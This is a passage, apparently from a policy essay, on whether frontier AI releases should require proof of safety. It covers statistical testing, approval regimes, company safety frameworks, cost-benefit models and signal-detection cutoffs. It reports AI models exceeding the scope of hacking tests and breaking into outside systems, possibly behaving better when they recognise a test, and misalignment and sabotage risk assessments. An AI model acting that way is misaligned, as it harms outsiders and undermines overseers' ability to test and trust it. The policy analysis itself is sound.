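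With 300 clean trials, the developer can claim a failure rate below about 1%. Claiming a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000. If one of those 3,000 trials fails, the lowest rate the developer can claim rises to about 0.16%, and claiming 0.1% again would take about 4,700 trials in total, with no further failures. The trials must also be independent, so 3,000 rewordings of the same ten requests are closer to ten trials than to 3,000.

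So a developer can prove a limited kind of negative. But the failure rate in a test is not the chance of harm after release, partly because test conditions differ from real ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests by the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a hacking exercise and affected real people and organisations. Nobody can infer a public product's failure rate from this figure, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases were off.

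The denominator can be just as misleading. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which the company's models had broken into outside systems during tests. The search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. A fourth turned up in transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Someone could report the result as three in 141,000 or as four in 481 million, rates that differ by a factor of more than two thousand. Most of the transcripts in the larger set showed no sign of internet access, so the models in them probably had no chance to break into anything. The missed incident also shows that failures can go unnoticed, so a developer that reports none may still have had some.

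The number of dangerous requests also matters. A model that fails 0.1% of the time and receives a million of them a day will fail about a thousand times a day. Most of those failures may do no damage, because an attacker also needs skill, materials and a poorly defended target. But attackers look for wording that works instead of choosing requests at random as a tester might, and once one of them finds it, others can copy it.

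A model might also recognise that it is in a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic acknowledges, among the limitations of its August argument, that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. If so, the model could have recognised the test in all 3,000 clean trials.

Counting disasters is not a practical way to show that releases are safe. To show by the same formula that fewer than 1% of releases end in disaster, a regulator would need about 300 comparable releases without one. Showing that a system meets Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit of one in ten million per year would take 30 million years of operation without a disaster. For the largest harms, the case therefore has to rest mainly on the argument, with counts supporting individual steps.

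### How the rule affects the search for danger

The burden of proof also changes how hard a company looks for problems. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that divides a fixed budget between developing a product and investigating its harms. Spending more on investigation makes the firm more likely to discover how harmful the product is, but leaves less money to make the product work. Whatever the firm discovers about the harm becomes public. The regulator acts only once the product is on the market. It can fine the firm if the harm is known, investigate if it is not, and sometimes ban the product without proof.

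A firm will investigate whether its product is harmful only if the regulator bans products whose harm is unknown and lets the firm keep some profit once the harm is known. If the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, investigating can only expose the firm to a fine. If the regulator bans them but takes the firm's entire profit in fines once the harm is known, the firm ends up with nothing whether or not it investigates.

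An approval regime can create that incentive, but it makes the incentive too strong. In a simple version of the model, a firm that spends a share *p* of its budget on investigation learns the harm with probability *p* and develops a working product with probability 1 − *p*. If it can sell only when both happen, its chance of selling is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when it spends half its budget on investigation. The socially optimal share is lower, because the regulator can still investigate when the firm fails to learn the harm. Figueroa and colleagues conclude that it is inefficient to put the whole burden on the firm.

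That conclusion depends on assumptions that fit frontier AI badly. One is that the product does no harm while the regulator investigates, but a released AI model could do damage during the inquiry. Another is that the regulator cannot investigate before release, but the UK institute and METR already test some models at that stage. Figueroa and colleagues also warn that technologies whose capabilities emerge suddenly may violate one of their mathematical conditions. Their result is a good reason for a regulator to run its own tests alongside the developer's, but a weaker reason to release the model before the regulator investigates.

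In a 2025 working paper, Figueroa and colleagues suggest that when regulators find a technology hard to understand, they should ban a product if its harm is still unknown after an investigation, but be lenient with a firm that reveals harm. For frontier AI, this could mean that a developer that reports a dangerous ability gets a chance to fix it and keep some of its profit. Without that leniency, the developer's lawyers might reasonably advise it not to look for dangerous abilities.

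### Drug approval as a model

Many proposals for AI approval use the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as their example. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested an "FDA-like regulatory regime" to Congress in 2023. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which the firm must run tests and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed.

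The combination gives firms a reason to test more, because the regulator's standard for release is usually higher than their own. It also rewards good behaviour over time. Drug companies make more profit from new products than from old ones, so even a rich company needs the regulator's goodwill for its next application.

Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make this work for drugs. The regulator can identify the product, a particular molecule, and the firms that make it. It can observe whether a firm is running tests, and firms would struggle to market a drug in secret. Above all, the regulator mostly knows what could go wrong. Many drugs strain the liver, for instance, and researchers have established ways to measure that risk and estimate its probability from trials.

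Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and Carpenter and Ezell think that approval may work best in an industry with few firms. The product is harder to define, because a developer can keep changing a model after approval and other companies can build it into their own systems. Frontier AI fits the testing condition least well. A clinical trial looks for fairly well-known harms in the people who take the drug, while a model may cause harms that nobody has listed and may harm people who never used it. The cyberattacks of summer 2026 happened during experiments, so testing a model can itself endanger outsiders.

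Critics also complain that the FDA has kept safe and effective medicines from patients. They object mainly to how high the agency sets its standard, and a legislature could copy the procedure with a lower one. The FDA already approves drugs with serious side effects when it judges that the benefits outweigh them. Carpenter and Ezell take no position on whether drug approval is efficient, and they expect that experience with other AI rules and better tests could remove some of the obstacles. For now, an agency could copy the FDA's power to refuse approval more easily than the clinical trials that inform its decisions.

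### When companies cannot rule out danger

Developers have already applied a mild version of the reversed burden to themselves. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, a set of protections for models that might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had not established that the model needed these protections. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it had decided to prepare them when its previous model did not require them, because it thought near-future models might.

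The protections included filters that monitor requests and answers and block dangerous ones, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's secure systems, since a thief would have to move a very large file. Anthropic acknowledged that the filters needed some extra computing power and might block legitimate questions. It reserved the right to remove the protections if it later found the model was below the threshold. Its default was therefore to release the model with restrictions while the doubt remained.

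A default like this depends on how well the restrictions work, so a regulator that accepts safeguards in place of proof about the model still needs proof that those safeguards are effective. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously overlooked eleven-month gap in its filters. Anthropic then revised its past assessment of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, judging it to be higher.

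OpenAI made a similar move in 2025. It began strengthening its biological safeguards in June, as its models approached the "High" threshold in its own safety framework. In July it rated ChatGPT Agent "High" as a precaution, but still released it. "High" is the second most severe level, according to MENA TECH. By December OpenAI was planning as though every new model could reach "High" for cyberattacks as well, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Its models' score on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November.

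The most disruptive case came in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical", the top level. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

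Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described some of the delay and extra computing that its precautions involved. The company had paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered. Part of the delay was a response to the Hugging Face attack, so the doubt about Astra does not account for all of it.

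One of the new procedures reverses the burden of proof on a small scale. When the monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have thirty minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A rule like this is workable because the question is narrow, the evidence is readily available, and a pause causes little disruption.

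These cases show that "cannot rule out" need not amount to a ban. They are weaker evidence that the approach makes anyone safer, because each company wrote its own threshold, judged its own evidence and chose its own default. The trigger is also becoming less useful for distinguishing between models. Once a company assumes that every new model may be dangerous, as OpenAI did for cyberattacks, every new model meets the trigger and safety depends entirely on the safeguards.

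### Probably low risk, but not proof

Anthropic has gone furthest in publishing its reasoning for others to criticize. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". In its next report, in February 2026, the company argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was also very low. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and did not think it adequately supported the conclusion. By August, Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

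In METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's misalignment argument, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low. But they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that this kind of assessment would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

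METR's best guess would have been enough for the models to pass under a law that required low risk to be more likely than not, but the same reviewers and evidence would not have been enough under a law that required low risk to be demonstrated. The reviewers did not find the models dangerous, so the burden and standard of proof would have been the only reason for a refusal.

They agreed mainly because of the limits of what the models could do, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its training. Those limits are hard to prove. In June, METR (2026) reported in *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5* that it had run the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's capabilities. It judged that the model probably could not reliably automate research projects of several weeks, but it based this judgment on past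 trends and information from Anthropic as well as the tests. An argument from inability also gets weaker as models become more capable, so a regulator who accepted it for Mythos 5 would need a different argument for some later model.

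## Assessing the same release by expected costs and benefits

A cost-benefit analysis can use a best guess like METR's, even though that guess would not satisfy a law that requires proof. Nearly all the difficulty of the analysis is in choosing the numbers.

### The procedure

The analyst should include doing nothing among the options and discount later outcomes by a few per cent a year. After working out each option's expected value, the analyst changes the doubtful numbers to see whether a different option comes out best. This step, called sensitivity analysis, matters a great deal for frontier AI because so many of the numbers are guesses.

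To include deaths in the total, analysts use the *value of a statistical life*, which measures what people will pay to reduce their own risk of dying by a small amount, not what any particular person is worth. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. American agencies use values of around $10 million or more, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025). At $10 million per death, the $2 trillion harm in the release case is equivalent to 200,000 deaths.

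The measure is harder to apply when the risk is large. Avoiding a 1% risk of death would be worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American GDP per person, about $85,000. Jones replies that the money protects the rest of a person's life, perhaps forty years or more, so it makes sense to spread the payment over a decade or two.

### Three options for the release

Let *p* be the chance that releasing the model today causes the $2 trillion harm. The expected value of releasing now, in billions of dollars, is 50 − 2,000*p*.

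Waiting six months gives up the first $25 billion of benefit. If the developer uses the time to build safeguards that cut the chance of harm by 80%, the expected harm falls to 400*p* and waiting is worth 25 − 400*p*. Never releasing the model is worth 0.

| Chance of harm (*p*) | Release now | Wait six months | Never release | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 40 | 23 | 0 | Release now |
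| 1% | 30 | 21 | 0 | Release now |
| 3% | −10 | 13 | 0 | Wait |
| 7% | −90 | −3 | 0 | Never release |

Waiting becomes better than release when *p* rises above the point where 25 − 400*p* equals 50 − 2,000*p*, which is 25/1,600, or about 1.56%. Refusal becomes better than waiting above 25/400, or 6.25%. At the developer's estimate of 1%, release is better than waiting by $9 billion. But someone could reasonably defend an estimate of 3%, at which waiting is better than release by $23 billion.

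The result depends just as much on the size of the harm. If the harm were $20 trillion instead of $2 trillion, both switch points would fall by a factor of ten, to about 0.16% and 0.63%, and the same 1% estimate would be a reason never to release the model.

The 80% is also a guess. Waiting gives up half the benefit, so if the safeguards removed exactly half the risk, waiting would always have half the net value of releasing now. A regulator would then do best to release now if doing so has positive net value and refuse if it has negative net value, and would never have a reason to wait. Waiting can be the best option only if six months of work removes more than half the risk, so a regulator who orders a delay needs some reason to expect that it will.

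The one-year limit on benefits affects only one of the switch points. Suppose the model would yield another $50 billion in a second year without adding any risk. Releasing now and waiting would both gain that $50 billion, so the switch between them would stay at 1.56%. The switch to refusal would rise from 6.25% to 18.75%, which makes permanent refusal much harder to justify for a model that would stay useful for years.

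### What an American agency has to show

President Clinton's 1993 order requires federal agencies to do a cost-benefit analysis of major regulations. *Circular No. A-4*, guidance from the president's budget office, applies this requirement to repeals as well as new rules. The order doesn't require developers to do such an analysis before releasing a model, and Congress and the states can also pass AI laws without one.

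A federal agency that wanted to impose the six-month wait would have to show that *p* is above 1.56%, because the rule would cost $25 billion and prevent $1,600*p* billion of expected harm. At 1%, it would prevent only $16 billion, less than it costs. Congress could instead forbid release unless the developer showed that *p* is below 1.56%. Both arrangements use the same formula, but if the evidence cannot settle whether *p* is 1% or 3%, the agency loses under the first and the developer loses under the second.

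Circular A-4 sets out how agencies should do the analysis, and it has changed twice in recent years. The Biden administration replaced the 2003 version in November 2023. President Trump's Executive Order 14192 revoked the replacement in early 2025 and restored the 2003 version, as EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* explains. The requirement to do the analysis remained in place throughout. Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, reports that Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center were still arguing in November 2026 that tax and transfer rules should be exempt from it.

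The two versions differ most visibly in their discount rates. The 2003 circular directs agencies to use both 3% and 7%. The 3% rate represents how much people prefer to have things sooner, and the 7% rate represents the average pre-tax return on private capital, according to the American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record*. The 2023 circular dropped the 7% rate and set a rate of 2%, with lower rates for the distant future, according to the National Law Review.

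These rates hardly affect the release case if the harm would come within a year, but they matter a great deal for slower harms. A $2 trillion loss fifty years from now counts as $743 billion today at 2%, $456 billion at 3%, and only $68 billion at 7%. An agency worried about a model's gradual effects on education or democratic politics, for example, would therefore find its rule harder to justify under the 2003 circular.

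Experts disputed the 2023 changes before a later president discarded them. The White House had asked outside reviewers to comment on the draft, and one of them reported in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* that the reviewers mostly thought its central changes on discounting, distribution and scope were ill-advised.

### Where the probability comes from

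Surveys of AI researchers are the most common source of probabilities for disaster. Jones reports that in one survey of more than 2,500 researchers, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, and the mean was above 10%. Other estimates are much higher. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites 25% from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and 75% from the AI Futures Project, which studies how AI development might unfold. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, regard doom as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods.

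These people are partly answering different questions. The 75% estimate covers an 18-month period in which AI develops at full speed from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at nearly everything, while the 25% estimate covers the period to the end of the century. Assessing the release requires a probability for one model, which none of these figures provides.

If fifty frontier releases share the total risk equally, a total of 5% is roughly 0.1% per release, 10% is 0.2%, 25% is 0.6%, and 75% is 2.7%. If the harm is $2 trillion, the analyst would release the model at any of the first three per-release risks and wait at the last. The risk is probably not divided equally, though, because later models are likely to be more dangerous. In Gan's scenario, three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three of the eighteen months.

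Analysts can also build a probability from its parts, as engineers do for nuclear plants. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a capable group tries to use the model for a major cyberattack, a 20% chance that it gets past the safeguards if it tries, and a 10% chance that the attack then causes the $2 trillion harm. Multiplying these gives a 1% chance of the harm. This estimate is easier to criticise than a single hunch, because a security expert can dispute the 20% without having an opinion on the rest. But errors in the parts also multiply. If every part is twice as high, the total is 8%, and if every part is half as high, it is about 0.13%. Any of the three options could be the best one within that range.

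When experts disagree, the analyst must also combine their estimates. Suppose five experts put the chance of harm at 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 3% and 8%. The median of 1% favours release, but the mean of 2.54% favours waiting by a wide margin. If the analyst trusts the experts equally, the mean is the right choice, because an expected value depends on the average probability. But the mean gives the most alarmed expert a lot of influence. Dropping the 8% estimate would lower it to about 1.2% and make release the best option again.

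A track record would help the analyst decide which forecasters to trust, but nobody can score a forecast about 2100 in time to use it. Analysts can score forecasters on questions that resolve within a year or two, although skill at those questions may not carry over to long-range ones.

The estimates from surveys and forecasters also concern a far worse outcome than $2 trillion of damage. At $10 million per life, the death of all eight billion people would cost $80,000 trillion, or 40,000 times as much as the harm in the release case. Refusal would then be the best option whenever *p* was above about one in 640,000, and even the lowest of the converted estimates is hundreds of times higher. However, it makes little sense to compare a harm of this size with $50 billion of benefit, because a technology powerful enough to kill everyone could presumably also do far more good than that. Economists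 who study extinction risk therefore use models with much larger benefits.

### Extinction against faster growth

Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024) is the best-known model of this kind. In its simplest version, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. Society should keep using AI as long as the expected loss from another year is smaller than the gain.

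A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times an average person's annual consumption. If the annual risk is 1%, the expected loss is 6% of a year's consumption and the gain is 10%, so society should use the AI. If the risk is 2%, the loss is 12% and society should stop immediately. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up", but they illustrate how a small change in an unknown risk can reverse the decision.

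As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare and staying alive becomes more valuable to them. How long society should run the AI at a 1% annual risk of extinction depends on how quickly this happens. If it happens slowly (log utility, in economists' terms), the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it happens faster, at a rate economists also consider reasonable, society should stop after four and a half years, with 57% more consumption and a 4% chance of extinction.

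In a second version, society faces the risk once, when it adopts the AI. If the value of extra wealth declines at the faster rate, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%. Infinite wealth would raise this only to 7.1%, because money can do a person only a limited amount of good. But if AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk would rise to 29%. Longer lives are the same kind of benefit as avoiding extinction, so they don't lose their value as people get richer.

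In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes the argument about longer lives much further. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a successful launch would give them 1,400 years, launching would increase their life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below about 97%, because even a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years. If success added only 20 years, the cutoff would be about 33%.

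The 97% figure depends heavily on what Bostrom counts. His calculation includes only people who already exist, so it gives no weight to the generations that extinction would prevent. It also treats a 3% chance of 1,400 years as slightly better than 40 years for certain, a trade few people would accept for themselves. Some of his later models allow for this reluctance, and he says that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out important factors needed to judge the best timeline overall.

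Neither calculation includes the option of waiting. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024) adds this option to Jones's model, along with economic growth that does not depend on AI, and finds that growth without AI weakens the case for accepting high risks. When Bostrom adds waiting to his own model, the best delay is longest when safety research makes fairly slow but steady progress. If progress is very fast, a short delay is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves too little to be worthwhile. Likewise, waiting cannot be the best option in the release case unless it removes more than half the risk.

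### How much to pay for safety

Jones (2025) assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much society should spend to make it safer. In the baseline, there is a 1% risk of extinction ten years from now, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Valuing each life at $10 million justifies spending this much to reduce the risk by a third of a percentage point, even with no value placed on future generations.

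Jones then ran the model ten million times with different values for the uncertain numbers. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly those in which the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. For example, if the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, society should spend nothing. The case for spending therefore depends on whether anyone can find an effective way to use the money, which surveys of how worried people are cannot show.

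The general conclusion does not require special concern for the distant future. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, including AI disasters. A government could accept this and still disagree with Jones about how much to spend.

Two models from late 2026 estimate the possible benefits of a delay. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimates, in which a company developing AI at full speed has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. In his alternative, the company spends a year using all its computing power for safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. Computing power keeps growing in the meantime, so development needs a smaller share of it and the company can use the rest for more safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls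 to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years.

Gan does not put a price on the catastrophe, so his cost-benefit analysis is incomplete, but it is easy to finish roughly. The plan cuts the risk by about 67 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if a catastrophe would cost more than about a fifth of the value of those services (0.13/0.67). Loss of human control over AI would surely cost more than that. The weak point in this analysis is the effectiveness of safety research, which nobody has measured in these terms. Gan calculates that if the research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no rule can guarantee both that monthly risk stays within his limit and that the delay lasts at most a year.

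*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a race between a leader and a follower. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if they race and 6.7% if both pause for two years. These numbers assume that the most dangerous phase of development would last 18 months at full speed. If that phase lasted 36 months, the same pause would leave a 26.1% chance of catastrophe. A regulator could still conclude that the pause is much safer than the race, but should not rely on the 6.7% figure.

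### How fast to adopt a new technology

A government might also allow a technology in some parts of the economy before others. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. In their model, the new technology has a 20% chance of turning out to be disastrous. If it does, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology by then cannot switch back.

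The best policy is to start slowly and speed up as the years pass without a disaster. By Bayes' rule, twenty such years reduce the chance of an eventual disaster from 20% to about 8%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and the old one at 2%, and almost 60 years if the new one grows at 3.8%.

A more capable technology should spread more slowly because it does more damage if it goes wrong, and because a short delay gives up little compared with the very large long-run benefits. This result holds only when the possible damage is large. If a disaster would cost a sector less than the technology produces there, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner.

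Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed however widely people use the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, objects that regulators may learn about harms only by watching people use the technology. In that case, faster adoption reveals problems sooner, and the argument for delay becomes an argument for faster adoption. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation and disruption to education as examples of harms that are hard to assess without real use.

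Gans is probably right about harms like these, which build up gradually and leave time to respond. His argument is much weaker for a harm that arrives all at once, because society would learn about it by suffering it. In the release case, the developer could learn a good deal without a full release, from a few hundred vetted customers whose access it can withdraw.

### Harms to people who do not share the benefits

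Companies that bear only part of the damage from a technology tend to adopt it too fast, and Acemoglu and Lensman point out that they may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. AI-generated disinformation, for instance, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax on using the technology can correct this if the government sets a separate rate for each sector, based on the expected damage that companies ignore. A single rate for all sectors cannot change which sectors adopt the technology first. A government that lacks the information to set separate rates can still improve the outcome by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

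Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) propose a related remedy for developers who do not bear all the harm they cause. They would limit how fast a developer may scale up its technology and adjust the limit as people learn more about the dangers. In separate work, Gans finds that making companies pay for damage afterwards works better than restricting them in advance in many situations. The release case is unlikely to be one of them, since the developer could pay at most $200 billion of the $2 trillion.

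Cost-benefit analysis corrects part of the problem by counting everyone's gains and losses. But it adds them into a single total, so one person's gain can cancel another's loss. A positive total means that the winners could in principle compensate the losers, but not that they will.

At a 1% risk, fair insurance against the harm in the release case would cost $20 billion. Users and the developer together could pay that from their $50 billion benefit and still be $30 billion better off. The developer could not pay it alone, because it earns only $5 billion from the release. Unless a government also collected money from users, people who never use the model would bear much of the risk without compensation.

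An analyst could instead give extra weight to harms that fall on people who don't benefit from the model. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* describes how the 2023 circular allowed agencies to weight effects by the incomes of the people affected, but that provision lapsed when the 2003 version returned. If the analyst counts every dollar of harm in the release case twice because most of the victims gain nothing, then at a 1% risk releasing now is worth $10 billion and waiting is worth $17 billion, so the best option changes without any change in the evidence.

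Leaving out harm to people abroad has the opposite effect. Under the 2003 circular, agencies should focus on effects on US citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately. Suppose half the harm would fall on other countries and an agency left it out of the main total. At a 3% risk, releasing now would be worth $20 billion and waiting $19 billion, so the agency would favour an immediate release. With the harm abroad included, releasing now would have an expected loss of $10 billion.

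## Where the two rules agree, where they part, and when to wait

The three-option calculation took the chance of harm as given. A regulator usually also has test results for the particular model, and must decide how alarming they have to be before restricting it. Kaivanto addresses this question using signal detection theory, the branch of statistics for telling a signal from noise.

### A noisy signal and a cutoff

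Suppose a set of tests gives each model a danger score. Harmful models score higher on average than harmless ones, but the tests are noisy, so some harmless models score high and some harmful ones score low. The regulator chooses a cutoff and restricts every model that scores above it. A lower cutoff catches more harmful models but also restricts more harmless ones.

The best cutoff is the one with the lowest expected loss from errors. It depends on the *prior* (the chance of harm before anyone sees the score), how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and how well the tests separate harmful models from harmless ones. *d′* ("d-prime") measures this separation. It is the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within each group. If *d′* is 0, the tests are no better than a coin toss. If it is 1, a randomly chosen harmful model outscores a randomly chosen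 harmless one 76% of the time, and if it is 3, 98% of the time.

The regulator should restrict a model if its score is at least *l\** times as likely to come from a harmful model as from a harmless one, where

*l\** = [P(harmless) / P(harmful)] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

The critical likelihood ratio *l\** is the odds that a model is harmless, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm relative to that of a miss. When harm is more common or more severe, *l\** is lower, so weaker evidence justifies a restriction.

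In the release case, refusing a harmless model forfeits $50 billion. Allowing a harmful one causes $2,000 billion of harm but still yields the $50 billion benefit, so a miss costs $1,950 billion, 39 times as much as a false alarm. At a 1% prior probability of harm, a model is 99 times as likely to be harmless as harmful, so *l\** is 99/39, or about 2.54.

To get error rates from this, Kaivanto assumes that harmless and harmful models' scores follow normal curves with the same standard deviation. The best cutoff is then ln(*l\**)/*d′* + *d′*/2 standard deviations above the harmless average. With *d′* = 1 and a 1% prior, this is 0.93 + 0.5 = 1.43. About 8% of harmless models and 33% of harmful ones score above this cutoff.

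| Prior chance of harm | *d′* | Harmless models restricted | Harmful models caught | Expected cost of errors per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 8% | 33% | $16.8 billion |
| 1% | 3 | 4% | 88% | $4.0 billion |
| 10% | 1 | 83% | 98% | $42.3 billion |
| 10% | 3 | 16% | 98% | $11.6 billion |

At a 1% prior with weak tests, the best rule lets two-thirds of the harmful models through, because there are 99 harmless models for each harmful one and catching many more of the harmful ones would mean restricting a large share of the harmless ones. At a 10% prior, with the same tests and costs, the best rule restricts five out of every six harmless models.

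Better tests reduce the need to choose between these errors. At the 10% prior, raising *d′* from 1 to 3 cuts false alarms from 83% to 16% while still catching about 98% of harmful models. This improvement saves about $31 billion per model at that prior and $13 billion at the 1% prior, so a regulator who expects many releases could justify spending heavily on better tests.

### How cost-benefit reasoning becomes precautionary

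In other words, the regulator should refuse a model if its chance of harm, given the test results, is above 50/2,000, or 2.5%. Release is therefore worthwhile only if the evidence makes the model at least 97.5% likely to be harmless. If the harm were $20 trillion, the required figure would be 99.75%, which is stricter than the criminal standard of proof. This requirement follows from the size of the harm, without a special precautionary principle.

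Kaivanto thinks regulators need the weak version because scientists normally use a different cutoff. By convention, many disciplines accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, whatever an error would cost. In the release case with *d′* = 1, that cutoff would catch only 26% of harmful models. At a 10% prior, its errors would cost about $147 billion per model, compared with $42 billion for the best cutoff. Kaivanto calls the precautionary principle a "patch" for this mismatch between science and policy. He thinks scientists and officials would not need the principle if they both worked with probabilities and costs.

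Kaivanto reserves the name "weak precaution" for cases so lopsided that practically no test result would change the decision to restrict. His illustration sets the margin for "practically" at 0.004, which means restricting at least 99.6% of harmless models. With *d′* = 1, the release case reaches that point only when the prior probability of harm is above about 37%. Below about 0.11%, the regulator should allow practically every model. In between, the decision depends on the evidence, and he recommends waiting and monitoring. So even when a miss is 39 times as bad as a false alarm, that alone does not justify automatic restriction if harm is rare.

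The middle range shrinks as the tests get worse. With *d′* = 0.5, it runs from about 0.6% to 10%, and with *d′* = 0 it disappears. The regulator then allows every model if the prior is below 2.5% and restricts every model if it is above. Kaivanto uses this to explain political polarisation. If people do not trust the tests, *d′* is effectively zero for them, so a group that puts the risk at 1% and a group that puts it at 5% will demand opposite policies whatever the tests show.

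The costs also depend on the restriction. A six-month wait with safeguards that remove 80% of the risk costs only $25 billion if the model is harmless, and it avoids $1,575 billion of expected loss if the model is harmful. A miss is therefore 63 times as costly as a false alarm. At a 1% prior with *d′* = 1, the best rule would delay about 17% of harmless models and 52% of harmful ones. The regulator should therefore order a delay on weaker evidence than a ban, and any claim that the evidence justifies "precaution" should specify the measure.

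### Harms that nobody may trade

The strong versions differ from cost-benefit analysis when they allow no trade-offs. Psychologists call values that people refuse to trade off *protected values*. For example, someone who regards every species as sacred will not accept the extinction of one for any amount of money. In the formula, such a value makes the cost of a miss infinite, so the critical likelihood ratio falls to zero and the regulator restricts every model, whatever its score.

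Under such a rule, better tests have no value unless they can remove all doubt. The developer in the release case could raise *d′* from 1 to 3 and still be refused, so it would have little reason to pay for the improvement.

Some supporters of innovation take the opposite position. In 2019 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued that "speculative concerns" should not hold back the concrete benefits of AI. Kaivanto reads this as a mirror image of the strictest form of precaution, with innovation as the protected value. If a false alarm has an infinite cost, the regulator should allow every model. He contrasts this with a weaker "innovation principle", under which officials need only count the loss from preventing useful inventions. That principle is compatible with weak precaution.

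A reversed burden of proof can still allow trade-offs. A law that required the developer to show that its model was 97.5% likely to be harmless would reproduce the cost-benefit rule in the release case.

### The value of finding out

So far the regulator has had to decide on today's evidence. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that the chance to learn more can change the best decision. They considered whether to preserve land or develop it. Someone who preserves it this year can still develop it next year, but development is permanent. If people will know more next year about what the land is worth, preserving it now has an extra benefit, which economists call *option value* or quasi-option value.

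The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest that might contain valuable genetic information. Preserving it for two periods is worth 320 if the information turns out to be valuable and 60 if not. Preserving it for one period and then clearing it for farming is worth 140. Someone who waits to find out can keep the forest if the information is valuable and clear it if not, and so gets either 320 or 140.

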